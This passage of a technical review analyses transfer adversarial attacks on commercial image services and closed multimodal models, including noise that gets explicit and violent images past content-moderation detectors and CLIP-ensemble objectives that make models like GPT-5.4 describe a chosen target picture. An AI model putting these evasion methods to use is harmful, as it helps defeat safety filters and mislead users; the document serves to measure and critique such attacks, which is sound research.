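At a noise density of 14.25 percent, the distortion is 48, well above the 31 measured for the most heavily altered images in the Clarifai test. Even the starting density of 5 percent gives at least 28.5. The procedure also kept adding noise until it succeeded, so the 100 percent success rate means little by itself. Still, the result shows that someone with no surrogate model and no knowledge of machine learning could make Google's service return no correct labels for a picture that people could still recognize.

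Hosseini and colleagues then filtered the noisy images before sending them again. For impulse noise they used a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, and for Gaussian noise a filter that removes fine detail. Google then mostly gave the filtered images the same labels as the originals. For example, it labelled a photograph of a gazelle "Mammal" (92 percent) and "Gazelle" (91 percent). With 10 percent noise the labels changed to "Ecosystem", "Leaf", "Forest" and "Flower", and after filtering "Mammal" and "Gazelle" returned with their original scores. The researchers suggest that Google could add such a filter without retraining its model. They expect filtering to help against adversarial changes too, but they tested it only on random noise.

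### Simple edits on classifiers and detectors

Two years later, noise and other simple edits also worked on other companies' services. Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, took 100 photographs of cats and added Gaussian or impulse noise, rotated them, or removed colour, each at four strengths. As in Goodman's cat test with a surrogate model, an image escaped if the top label was not "cat". The paper's summary gives escape rates of 98 percent on Google and Clarifai, 100 percent on Microsoft and 54 percent on Amazon. On three of the four services, edits that take a few lines of code had escape rates at least as high as the roughly 90 percent Goodman reports for images crafted on a surrogate.

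Some of the edits were no more destructive than an adversarial attack. The impulse noise had a density of only 1 to 4 percent, giving an RMSD of at least 13 at the weakest setting and 26 at the strongest. Hosseini and colleagues needed much more noise on Google, probably because they required every old label to disappear, while Goodman and Wei checked only the top label.

Goodman and Wei also blended each cat with a background picture, which raised the escape rate on Amazon to 98 percent. The rate was close to 100 percent on every service when the cat made up only 10 to 20 percent of the blend. They show that a person can still see the cat in such an image, but a service that describes the background instead is not clearly wrong.

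Filters for banned content are a harder test for simple edits, since a company has more reason to make them robust. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, tested services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and Baidu that flag explicit images, violence or politicians. They collected 100 images of each kind and dropped those that a service already missed. This removed many images, since Microsoft's detector had flagged only 54 of the 100 explicit images and Google's only 30 of the 100 violent ones. An edit counted as a success only if the verdict changed completely, for instance from explicit to normal.

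Gaussian noise succeeded between 2 and 76 percent of the time, depending on the service and the kind of content. Impulse noise succeeded on every image, but Li and colleagues increased the noise until it did. The table shows how often explicit images with Gaussian noise got past each detector, with and without a filter to clean up the image first. The median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood.

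| Detector | No filter | Gaussian filter | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 46% | 22% | 37% |
| Microsoft | 56% | 20% | 40% |
| Google | 54% | 38% | 43% |
| Alibaba | 3% | 10% | 42% |
| Baidu | 2% | 5% | 4% |

The filters helped the three detectors that noise had fooled most, but on Alibaba's detector the median filter raised the share of missed images from 3 to 42 percent. The median filter also had mixed results against impulse noise. It cut the noise's success rate on explicit images from 100 to 8 percent at Amazon, but Microsoft's and Google's detectors still missed every image and Baidu's missed 90 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that no single filter would stop all these edits and that filtering also somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

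Google's SafeSearch missed 54 percent of the images with random noise here, compared with 38 or 39 percent of the explicit images that Jia and colleagues had earlier altered with the momentum attack. The noise may have been much stronger than the attack, so this does not show that the attack was useless.

### A control of the same size as the attack

Mao and colleagues come closest to a proper control on commercial services. Their random images make a good comparison with FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the surrogate's gradient once and uses only its sign. The sign shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the surrogate's error. FGSM then shifts every value in that direction by the same amount, here 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 25.5 on a scale from 0 to 255.

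To make the random images, the researchers also shifted every value by 0.1, but chose up or down at random. The largest change and the RMSD are the same as for FGSM, apart from the effect of values too close to black or white to shift by the full 0.1.

The FGSM misclassification rates in the table are estimates, each calculated by adding terms from the paper's regressions. For VGG-16 on Google, the rate is 0.451, the sum of 0.171 for the service, 0.202 for FGSM and 0.078 for the choice of VGG-16. For ResNet-18, it is 0.307, the sum of 0.234 for the service and 0.073 for FGSM.

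| Service | Random directions | FGSM from ResNet-18 | FGSM from VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 39.1% | about 31% | about 45% |
| Baidu | 36.7% | about 27% | about 42% |
| Alibaba | 25.4% | about 14% | about 30% |
| Amazon | 16.5% | about 15% | about 29% |

With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, FGSM did worse on all four services than raising or lowering each pixel value at random. With VGG-16, it did better by 5 to 12 percentage points. Most of FGSM's apparent success could therefore come from the size of the change.

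The comparison isn't exact. The regressions give fitted averages, and another version of the ResNet-18 regression gives 26 percent for Google. The surrogates also differed in training, not only in architecture. The ResNet-18 figures are for a network trained from scratch on about 4,000 photographs, while the VGG-16 network was pretrained on a large dataset. A gradient from a poorly trained surrogate may be a bad guide to a commercial model.

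Mao and colleagues also selected their random images, drawing new patterns until one fooled a surrogate or they had made 1,000 attempts. This selection uses the surrogate's predictions, though not its gradient, and probably favours patterns that are a little more harmful than average. Ordinary noise of the same size might have scored lower, in which case more of the FGSM images' success would be due to FGSM itself. The effect may be small, though, because an image at the resolution they used has nearly 800,000 values, and random patterns with that many values tend to disturb a model about equally.

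Mao and colleagues ran this test to learn whether the overall size of a change matters more than the largest change to any one value, and they conclude that it does. But given their results, readers can learn little about an attack from a misclassification rate of 30 or 40 percent on Google unless researchers also report the rate that random noise of the same size causes.

### Correcting for failures that would happen anyway

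A simple formula takes such failures out of an attack's success rate. Suppose a share c of the images would fail without any attack, or with noise alone. An attack can cause new failures only among the remaining 1 − c. If it causes them in a share e of those, and rescues none of the images that would have failed anyway, the total failure rate is

a = c + (1 − c) · e,

and therefore

e = (a − c) / (1 − c).

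In words, the corrected rate is the attack rate minus the control rate, divided by 1 minus the control rate. Microsoft's service missed 42 of Goodman's 100 cats before any alteration. If 90 of the altered cats escaped, the corrected rate is

(0.90 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.83.

The attack caused 48 new failures among the 58 cats that Microsoft's service had recognised. Correcting for clean mistakes lowers Microsoft's failure rate from 90 to 83 percent, and the attack still looks strong. The 90 percent rate on Amazon, which missed only one clean cat, barely changes. The correction does not account for the effect of distortion, because the control was an unaltered photograph.

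Controlling for noise makes a much bigger difference. For FGSM from VGG-16, the formula leaves about 15 percent on Amazon, 10 percent on Google, 9 percent on Baidu and 7 percent on Alibaba. For ResNet-18 every result is negative, which means the attack did no better than the control.

FGSM is a weak attack, though, and random noise explains less of the success of stronger ones. In Liu and colleagues' laboratory noise test, the four networks other than VGG-16 misclassified 14 to 33 percent of the noisy photographs, but 78 to 95 percent of the untargeted images crafted on VGG-16, which were altered slightly less. After correction for noise, the attack still accounts for 74 to 93 percent, so random noise explains only a small part of the transfer between public networks.

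The best results on Google remain high after a harsh correction. Zhu and colleagues removed the true class from Google's entire list for 86.6 percent of their images, changing no pixel value by more than 16. Setting c to the 39.1 percent from the random control reduces this to 78 percent. The correction is probably too large, because the random changes were larger and Zhu and colleagues had already excluded photographs that Google did not recognise. The same correction reduces the result for PGD, the standard attack in the same test, from 50.6 percent to 19 percent. These figures are rough because the random control came from a study with different photographs and different lists of acceptable labels, but the gap between the two attacks is wide enough to matter.

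The formula works only if the control matches the attack. Using the 98 percent escape rate of the simple edits on Google as the control for Goodman's surrogate attack would give a negative value. That comparison would be unfair because some of those edits change an image far more than the attack did.

### Changes in the service over time

A service's response to a clean image can also change over time. Cummaudo and colleagues repeatedly sent the same unaltered photographs to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's labelling services over 11 months, from April to August 2018 and from November 2018 to March 2019. They do not reveal which service gave which results, but one changed its top label for 16.19 percent of 1,650 photographs from the researchers' own collections and for 5.85 percent of 5,000 photographs from COCO, a public dataset.

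Some of the changes were not corrections. A follow-up study, *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues, 2020), compared one service's answers from November 2018 and March 2019 and found that the top label had changed for 331 of 6,680 images. In 62 cases the new label was more specific, as when "natural foods" became "granny smith". In 78 it was more general, and in the other 191 it described a different aspect of the image, as when "girl" became "photography".

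Comparing only the top labels can be misleading, because a label can lose first place even when the service's confidence in it rises. In November, the top label for a photograph of a sheep was "sheep", with a confidence of 0.962. By March, the top label was "mammal" and "sheep" had dropped to third place, although its confidence had risen to 0.982.

Drift of this size cannot explain the high success rates. If 16 percent of top labels had changed without an attack, an attack that changed 85 percent would still have a corrected rate of 82 percent. Drift matters more when researchers compare two attacks. If they tested one in November and the other in March, an update to the service in between could have produced a 5-point lead.

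Drift also makes it harder to repeat an old test. If the 2016 images fooled Clarifai less often today, the company might have made its model more robust to adversarial images, made it more robust to damage of every kind, or changed its labels. A researcher could not identify the cause from the adversarial images alone. They would also have to send the originals and noisy versions in the same session, and compare the corrected rates rather than the raw ones. An equivalence dictionary would need rebuilding too, since one that accepts only "sheep" may work with one version of a model and fail with the next.

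The services seem steady enough within a single session for such comparisons. When the top label stayed the same, its confidence typically changed by less than a millionth between requests, even when they were about eight days apart.

### Why noise rarely hits a chosen target

Noise can account for much of the success of untargeted attacks, especially weak ones, but it can hardly explain images that receive a label the attacker chose in advance. Random noise can make a model misclassify a pug, but it is unlikely to produce "sea lion" in particular. In Liu and colleagues' noise test, the matching rate, or share of images given the target label, was 0 percent. At the highest noise level, GoogLeNet misclassified about 6,400 of 10,000 images, with 100 noisy versions of each photograph. If those errors had been spread evenly over the 999 wrong labels, only about six would have matched their targets.

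Accidental hits are more likely on a commercial service that returns many labels. Google's labels for the noisy gazelle included "Flower" and "Leaf", although the image contained only a gazelle and random noise. If an attacker had been aiming for "rose hip", a grader might well have accepted either label as close to the target. The 18 percent targeted result on Clarifai may also include accidental hits.

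The images crafted on VGG-16 alone, with their matching rate of 2 percent, provide a partial control for it. The formula then gives

(0.18 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) = 0.16,

so nearly all of the effect remains. The VGG-16 images were less distorted than the ensemble images, but for accidental matches to explain the whole 18 percent, the extra distortion would have had to make them nine times as common.

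A researcher could measure accidental matches without sending the service any more images. A grader would compare each response with the real target and with a target taken from another photograph, without knowing which was which. If the grader matches "wood" and "outdoors" to "apiary" about as often when the attacker was aiming for something else, those matches are not evidence that the targeted attack worked.

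## Studies across several services and many attack settings

Most tests on commercial services used a few attacks against one company's model, so the results may be specific to those attacks and that model. Mao and colleagues, who ran the random-direction control, varied the service, the surrogate and the attack in a single study.

### How Mao and colleagues set up their study

The researchers attacked the vision services of Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba on two tasks. For object classification, they used 20 photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes. For gender classification, they used 100 portraits of men and 100 of women from Adience, a public collection of faces. Google doesn't offer gender classification, so they tested only the other three services on that task.

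For each task, the researchers made adversarial versions of the same 200 photographs under 180 settings, which gave 36,000 images. A ResNet surrogate was used in 162 of the settings, which covered every combination of three depths (18, 34 and 50 layers), two starting points (with or without pretraining), three kinds of training data and nine attacks. The other 18 settings presumably combine the nine attacks with two more surrogates, VGG-16 and Inception-v3.

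A pretrained surrogate had already been trained on all of ImageNet. The training data were plain photographs, photographs with random changes such as rotations and colour shifts (data augmentation), or photographs mixed with adversarial versions of themselves (adversarial training).

Mao and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (25.5 on a scale from 0 to 255). They wanted the largest change that people would not notice, but they concede that some of the noise is visible and call their experiments a stress test. They graded the object labels with their equivalence dictionary and confidence thresholds.

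### The average rates

| Service | Misclassification rate | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These figures come from a regression on the 162 ResNet settings. A regression describes each setting's rate as a sum of terms, such as one for the service and one for the attack, and chooses the terms that minimize the squared errors. In the simplest version, the service is the only term, and the value that minimizes the squared errors is the average, so Google's 23.2 percent is its average rate over the 162 settings. Mao and colleagues describe it as what an inexperienced attacker who chose settings at random could expect.

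The researchers' warning against ranking the services also applies to these averages, and the order depends on the measure. Alibaba has the lowest misclassification rate but nearly the highest matching rate. Baidu has the lowest matching rate but the second-highest misclassification rate. A low confidence threshold could produce Alibaba's pattern, because it lets more labels count for both the true class and the target. But Baidu had the same 10 percent threshold, so this can't be the whole explanation.

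The attacks may not have caused all of Google's failures. DeepFool, one of the nine attacks, looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, and such small changes rarely fool another model. Yet for a surrogate without pretraining, the regression terms add up to a DeepFool misclassification rate of about 18.5 percent on Google, compared with about 2 percent on Amazon and Alibaba. Google may have failed to return an acceptable label for many of those photographs even before they were altered. But Mao and colleagues say the four services were similarly accurate on unaltered images, which suggests that such failures do not explain the whole gap. The failure rate on the 200 unaltered photographs would show how much to subtract from Google's misclassification rate.

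The standard errors of the misclassification averages, 0.4 percentage points, understate the uncertainty because they measure variation between settings, and every setting used the same 200 photographs from ten classes. Other classes could give quite different averages. In *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022), one attack on Google reached the target "bulldog" 61 percent of the time but "parachute" only 23 percent. Some of that gap comes from the grading, which counted "dog" as a bulldog but accepted only the exact word for a parachute.

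Gender classification avoids the problem of matching labels because there are only two answers. On average, the attacks made Amazon label 2.8 percent of the women as men, Baidu 6.9 percent and Alibaba 8.2 percent. The rates for men labeled as women were 3.6 percent for Amazon, 11.7 percent for Baidu and 4.9 percent for Alibaba. The low average success rates are therefore not due only to dictionaries that accept a wide range of labels as correct.

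### One-step attacks and the size of the change

In a regression on the ResNet settings, the choice of service accounted for about 65 percent of the variation in misclassification rates. Adding pretraining and the training data raised this to 66 percent, and adding the attack raised it to 90 percent. The surrogate's depth explained no measurable additional variation.

The next table shows each attack's effect in percentage points relative to UAP, an attack that computes one change to apply to many images.

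| Attack | How it works | Misclassification | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LLC | One step towards the surrogate's least likely label | +7.8 | −1.0 |
| FGSM | One step away from the true label | +7.3 | +2.1 |
| PGD | FGSM in repeated steps | +0.3 | +2.0 |
| LLC | Step-LLC in repeated steps | +0.2 | −2.8 |
| RFGSM | A random step, then an FGSM step | 0.0 | +2.4 |
| CW2 | A minimal change towards a chosen label | −4.7 | −2.6 |
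| BLB | A minimal change towards a chosen label, by an older method | −4.8 | −2.5 |
| DeepFool | A minimal change towards any wrong label | −5.0 | +1.5 |

FGSM and Step-LLC caused more misclassification than PGD and LLC, which repeat the same kind of step. The attacks that minimise the change to the image did worst, although one of them, CW2, fooled the surrogates every time. In their conference slides, Mao and colleagues report a gap between FGSM and CW2 of 12 percentage points for misclassification and 5 for matching. They suggest that attacks that extract too much information from the surrogate transfer poorly.

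A simpler explanation is that the attacks change images by different amounts. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, point out that PGD, unlike FGSM, changes many pixel values by much less than the limit. Under a limit of 16, PGD's images have an RMSD of only about 7. In a test with public ImageNet networks, the researchers stopped seven attacks once their images reached an RMSD of 15. Almost all then fooled nine unseen networks about equally often.

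Perturbation size may also explain why RFGSM did no better than PGD at causing misclassification. If the random step and the computed step each use half the budget, they cancel out on about half of the pixel values. The other half change by the full 0.1, so the RMSD is about 0.07 instead of 0.1.

Mao and colleagues measured total size by the L2 norm, which for images of equal resolution is the RMSD times a constant. Its correlation with the misclassification rate was above 0.8, while the correlation for the largest pixel change was at most 0.41. The two measures of size also correlate with each other, at 0.51, so the researchers subtracted the part of the second result that the L2 norm could explain:

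r(largest change, M) − r(largest change, L2) · r(L2, M).

Here r is a correlation and M is the misclassification rate. The remainder was between −0.04 and −0.07 on all four services, so the largest change alone predicted almost nothing. However, the attacks being compared differed in more than size, and only the random-direction images tested size without a gradient.

### Choosing and training the surrogate

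Pretraining lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points but raised the matching rate by 2.0. Mao and colleagues argue that this undermines the usual idea that a surrogate works better the more it resembles the target, because greater resemblance should help both kinds of attack. Pretrained surrogates were also about 5 percent more accurate, so an attacker can't choose a surrogate by accuracy alone.

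In the gender test, pretraining made the attacks more successful, by 1.9 points for women labelled as men and 1.3 points for the reverse. The researchers suspect that pretraining helps more on simpler tasks, but their method also differed between the tests, since they retrained the whole pretrained network for gender but only its last layer for objects. Adversarial training made the gender attacks less successful, by 2.1 points for women labelled as men and 1.6 points for the reverse, but had little effect on the object rates. Data augmentation changed the average rates on either task by at most about a point.

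Surrogate depth had no consistent effect. The three ResNet depths did about equally well on object classification, while ResNet-50 did somewhat worse than ResNet-18 on gender classification. In a separate test with VGG surrogates, VGG-16 raised the misclassification rate by 7.8 points over VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 made no difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that a surrogate of suitable depth works better than simpler or deeper ones. The VGG results support this only weakly, because the same peak would appear if VGG-16 happened to be a good surrogate for reasons unrelated to its depth.

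They also conclude that no family of architectures dominates, contrary to earlier laboratory work that favoured VGG. Their regressions suggest that VGG-16 is an exception. Averaged over the nine attacks, its terms add up to misclassification rates of about 30 percent on Google, 27 on Baidu, 15 on Alibaba and 14 on Amazon, which is 7 to 9 percentage points above the ResNet average on each service. The other three VGG networks come within about a point of the ResNets, so the individual network seems to matter more than its family.

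An attacker might also prefer images that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence. A common measure of confidence is the gap between the raw scores of the top two labels, but doubling all of a network's raw scores doesn't change its predicted labels. Mao and colleagues found that this gap did not reliably predict success, whereas the gap between the top two probabilities did. When they required a larger raw-score gap for CW2, they lost about a quarter of the images without improving results on Amazon.

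In every comparison, adversarial images made from photographs that the surrogate already misclassified before the attack transferred at least as well as those made from other photographs. Mao and colleagues recommend starting from such photographs. But the service may also misclassify these photographs without an attack, so some of the advantage may come from the photographs rather than the attack.

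### Do the targeted results contradict Liu and colleagues?

Mao and colleagues say their matching rates, all significantly above zero, differ from Liu and colleagues' conclusion that targeted attacks "almost never transfer". The disagreement is small, partly because Liu and colleagues wrote this about existing attacks on a single surrogate, for which 0 to 4 percent of images produced the target label on another network. Liu and colleagues' ensemble attack did much better, both on held-out networks and on Clarifai. Mao and colleagues' rates of 2.9 percent on Baidu and 3.8 percent on Amazon, though significantly above zero, are also within the 0 to 4 percent range.

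The two teams also defined a match differently, and seven of the nine attacks in the newer study were untargeted. The two targeted attacks, CW2 and BLB, had some of the lowest matching rates. Combining CW2's term with the averages gives it a matching rate of about 7 percent on Google and Alibaba, 1 percent on Amazon and less than 1 percent on Baidu. The Google and Alibaba rates are somewhat higher than the older paper's results would suggest, though overlapping label lists could explain part of the difference.

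### What stronger attacks achieve

An average over many weak attacks is a poor measure of what a capable attacker can achieve. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) compares three attacks crafted on a vision transformer, using 50 photographs that the services had classified correctly. The attacks succeeded 76 to 86 percent of the time on Baidu and 74 to 80 percent on Alibaba, compared with Mao and colleagues' averages of 19.3 and 6.4 percent. Qin and colleagues achieved 68.4 percent for targeted attacks on Google, also far above the average matching rate of 10.0 percent, although they graded success differently.

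In the 2025 tests by Niu and colleagues, four newer attacks nearly always did more damage than the 2017 momentum attack on Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, but all four did less damage on Huawei. Huawei's accuracy fell to 25.0 percent under the momentum attack, but only to between 34.2 and 49.8 percent under the newer ones.

The broadest comparison of newer attacks is *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023; final version in an IEEE journal, 2026). They note that Mao and colleagues tested only attacks published before 2017. Zhao and colleagues compared 23 attacks from 2018 to 2023 with PGD as a baseline, all with a budget of 16. On public models, they used 5,000 ImageNet photographs. On Google, cost limited them to 100 adversarial images per attack, and they counted any change in the top label as a success.

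The researchers sorted the attacks into five groups by the part of the process each one changes. The table gives untargeted success rates, in percent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Group | What the attacks change | Google | DenseNet-121 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD baseline | – | 55 | 79.6 | 21.2 |
| Gradient stabilisation | Steady the steps, for example with momentum | 59–63 | 85.7–92.1 | 31.1–33.3 |
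| Input augmentation | Compute gradients on resized, shifted or otherwise varied copies | 61–67 | 86.7–99.0 | 26.5–36.9 |
| Feature disruption | Disturb the surrogate's intermediate features | 62–74 | 61.8–97.5 | 26.1–61.8 |
| Surrogate refinement | Modify or retrain the surrogate | 60–79 | 77.7–99.5 | 27.3–73.3 |
| Generative modelling | Train a second network to produce the changes | 67–94 | 82.1–99.6 | 34.8–82.1 |

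GAPF, which trains a generator to disturb the surrogate's features, had the highest success rate against Google, at 94 percent. With 100 test images, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 88 to 97 percent, compared with about 45 to 64 percent for PGD. These intervals are far enough apart to show that GAPF outperformed PGD, but the many attacks that scored between 59 and 68 percent are too close together to rank.

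The absolute rates on Google are harder to interpret. PGD changed the top label 55 percent of the time here, but Mao and colleagues' regression estimates its misclassification rate on Google at about 24 percent, even though they used a larger budget. The surrogates differed, but the looser rule for success here probably matters too. Zhao and colleagues didn't test random noise on Google, so it's unclear from their results how much of the 55 percent comes from distortion alone.

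Each attack in this comparison uses only its core technique, and combining techniques can raise the success rate. Under the same rule, Liang and Xiao had a success rate of 75.6 percent on Google with a baseline that combines several techniques, higher than any of the five input augmentation attacks.

### What changes when the comparison is fair

Zhao and colleagues argue that unequal settings made some newer attacks look better than they were. For example, VT averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, while the older DI uses resized and padded copies. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, VT with 20 copies succeeded 68.62 percent of the time, and DI with one copy succeeded 65.38 percent of the time. When DI also used 20 copies, its success rate rose to 76.46 percent.

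When all five input augmentation attacks used the same number of copies, DI did better on public models than the four later attacks. On Google, DI's success rate was 65 percent and the best later attack's was 67 percent, a difference of two images, which is too small to confirm or contradict that ranking.

The number of rounds can also distort a comparison. The three gradient stabilisation attacks reached their best results within 10 rounds, and further rounds could make them worse because the images began to fit the surrogate too closely. The other iterative attacks needed more, so Zhao and colleagues gave them 50. They recommend plotting success against the number of rounds instead of using the same number for every attack.

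Their tests of surrogate refinement support Mao and colleagues' conclusion that a more accurate surrogate does not necessarily produce images that transfer better. An unmodified ResNet-50 classified all the test images correctly, and PGD images crafted on it fooled DenseNet-121 79.6 percent of the time. IAA, a method that adjusts the network to improve transfer, reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 34.9 percent but raised the success rate to 99.5 percent.

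Zhao and colleagues studied targeted attacks only briefly. On public models, two of the three gradient stabilisation attacks produced the target label less than 3 percent of the time, and the third reached 9.4 percent on average. The public models and the surrogates were all trained on ImageNet, so the findings on fair settings may not carry over to a service with different training data. The only commercial system they tested was Google's.

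### Stronger attacks are often easier to see

All 23 attacks had the same limit on the largest pixel change, but nearly all of them damaged the image more than PGD did. Zhao and colleagues measured this partly by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which converts to an approximate RMSD by

RMSD = 255 / 10^(PSNR/20).

| Attack | PSNR (decibels) | Approximate RMSD | Success on Google |
|---|---|---|---|
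| PGD | 28.1 | 10.0 | 55% |
| DI | 28.0 | 10.2 | 65% |
| GAPF | 25.4 | 13.7 | 94% |
| Momentum | 24.9 | 14.6 | 61% |
| CDA, another generative attack | 24.2 | 15.7 | 86% |

The total size of the change to an image is not enough to predict whether an attack will succeed. The momentum attack altered images slightly more than GAPF did but changed Google's top label far less often. DI and PGD made changes of about the same size, but DI fooled DenseNet-121 99.0 percent of the time, compared with 79.6 percent for PGD. Mao and colleagues found a strong link between size and success among older attacks, and Chen and colleagues mainly varied the method for taking steps, so neither result means that all attacks of equal size transfer equally well.

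Zhao and colleagues also asked ten graduate students to judge 3,000 pairs of adversarial images made from ten photographs. The students gave the lowest ratings for visual quality to the generative attacks, the group that included the most successful attacks on Google. The students already knew about adversarial images and saw two versions together, so the test doesn't show whether someone who saw only one would notice anything wrong.

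The changes to an image can also reveal which attack someone used. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to identify which of the 23 attacks or PGD had produced an altered image, and it was right about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent for random guessing. It identified the generative attacks perfectly. The wrong labels can also reveal the attack, since the public networks labelled almost every CDA image "harp".

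## Services that answer in sentences

Most of the services tested so far return a list of labels that a grader can check. Closed multimodal models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash take an image and a question and answer in sentences. Their weights and training data are as secret as Clarifai's were in 2016, and they have no label list in which an attacker could look up a target answer such as "stupa".

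A targeted attack is still possible, and the usual test uses two photographs. The attacker alters a source photograph, for example of a bird on a branch, which a person must still be able to recognise afterwards. The attack succeeds if the model describes the altered photograph much as it would describe the target photograph, for example of a street market.

### Aiming at a picture instead of a label

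As in Zhang and colleagues' attack on explicit-content filters, the attacker uses public encoders such as CLIP as surrogates and alters an image to move its embedding towards that of the target picture. CLIP embeds text in the same space, so the embedding of a photograph of a market lies close to that of the words "a busy street market".

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, state the objective in a general form. (An MLLM is a multimodal large language model.) Given a source x, a target picture t and several surrogates f₁, f₂ and so on, the attacker looks for the x* that minimises

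Σ Wⱼ · Lⱼ( fⱼ(x*), fⱼ(t) ),

while no pixel value moves more than a budget ε from x. Wⱼ is the weight of surrogate j, and Lⱼ measures how far apart the two images are for that surrogate. The simplest choice for Lⱼ is 1 − cos( fⱼ(x*), fⱼ(t) ), which is 0 when the two embeddings point the same way. The search usually runs for 300 rounds with a budget of 16.

Much of this attack comes from the ensemble attack of 2016. The attacker still uses a weighted combination of several surrogates and sends the target model no trial images. But the new objective specifies the target with a picture, where the 2016 objective used the surrogates' probability for a label. The attack therefore no longer depends on the service having a word for what the picture shows.

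The new objective shares a weakness with the old one, because a high average can hide large differences between surrogates. Suppose one altered image has cosines of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 with the target picture on three surrogates, and another has 0.6 on all three. The first has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.60, even though it barely resembles the target on one surrogate. O-Attack, the method in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of 1, the first image drops to 0.49 and the second stays at 0.60.

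O-Attack also uses CLIP's text encoder to pull the image towards captions of the target picture and away from captions of the source. Without the captions, its success rate on GPT-5.4 fell from 77 to 52 percent.

Other methods change what the surrogates compare. M-Attack, from 2025, compares random crops of the image with the target picture, so that details count as well as the overall impression. PRAF-Attack, introduced in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), starts with a low-resolution version of the target picture and sharpens it in three stages. It also matches features from the surrogates' middle layers and ignores the 40 percent of image patches that least resemble the target. The middle layers matter most. Leaving them out cut the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 69 to 36 percent in a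 test on 100 pairs of photographs.

Using several surrogates helped here, as it had on Clarifai. In tests by Yuan and colleagues on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, M-Attack succeeded 1 to 2 percent of the time with a single CLIP encoder and 23 to 49 percent of the time with three encoders. The success rate of their own method rose from 6–23 percent to 45–77 percent. A strong enough method can partly make up for a small ensemble, though. O-Attack averaged at least 60 percent with only one surrogate over six models, two of which have public weights.

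### A language model as the grader

An equivalence dictionary doesn't work for free text, so researchers have the target model describe both the altered photograph and the target picture. A language model, often GPT-4o, then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack counts as a success if the rating reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. Wang and colleagues and *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* publish the same rating scale.

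| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Almost the same meaning |
| 0.8–0.9 | Same subject, closely related descriptions |
| 0.7–0.8 | Same subject and core meaning, some different details |
| 0.5–0.7 | Same subject, but another perspective or missing details |
| 0.3–0.5 | Same general theme, different descriptions |
| 0.0–0.2 | Different subjects |

Unlike the graders of the Clarifai test, this judge receives only two short texts and is not told which attack produced the image, so it cannot favour one method. It also handles synonyms and can grade thousands of responses by the same written rule.

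However, the judge is not told what the source photograph showed. It is also instructed to overlook fine details and to allow extra information that does not contradict the other text, so a response that mentions both the bird and the market could pass. The success rate measures matching, and no accompanying figure measures how often the original content disappeared. The prompts may also hide some of the remaining original content, because Wang and colleagues asked for at most 20 words, and a model with that limit will probably name only the main subject.

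### How far the threshold decides the result

Wang and colleagues graded the same responses at five thresholds. They used 1,000 pairs of photographs and a budget of 16. The averages in the table cover all six closed models they tested: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, two versions of Gemini and two of Claude.

| Attack | Model | Above 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAF-Attack | GPT-4o | 92.5% | 81.4% | 73.7% | 54.3% | 20.6% |
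| PRAF-Attack | GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 40.8% | 31.8% | 17.7% | 3.0% |
| PRAF-Attack | Average of six | 75.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% | 30.5% | 9.6% |
| M-Attack | GPT-4o | 68.1% | 47.8% | 38.3% | 22.4% | 6.4% |
| M-Attack | GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 9.8% | 6.5% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| M-Attack | Average of six | 43.4% | 26.1% | 19.9% | 10.1% | 2.0% |

PRAF-Attack usually succeeds against GPT-5.4 at the main threshold of 0.5, but it fails more than four times in five at 0.8. An attack meets the lower threshold if the model names the attacker's subject, and the higher one only if the model gives nearly the description the attacker wanted. The lower threshold is enough for someone who wants a picture of a bird to be described as any kind of market.

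The threshold in the 0.9 column is probably too strict for most purposes. Two accurate descriptions of the same picture might not always reach 0.9, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often they would.

PRAF-Attack beats M-Attack at every threshold, but the size of its advantage depends on the threshold. On GPT-5.4, PRAF-Attack succeeds 2.6 times as often as M-Attack at 0.5 and more than 8 times as often at 0.8. The order of the target models can also change. Gemini 2.5 looks easier to fool than Claude 4.7 at 0.5, with success rates of 81.3 and 76.5 percent, but slightly harder at every higher threshold.

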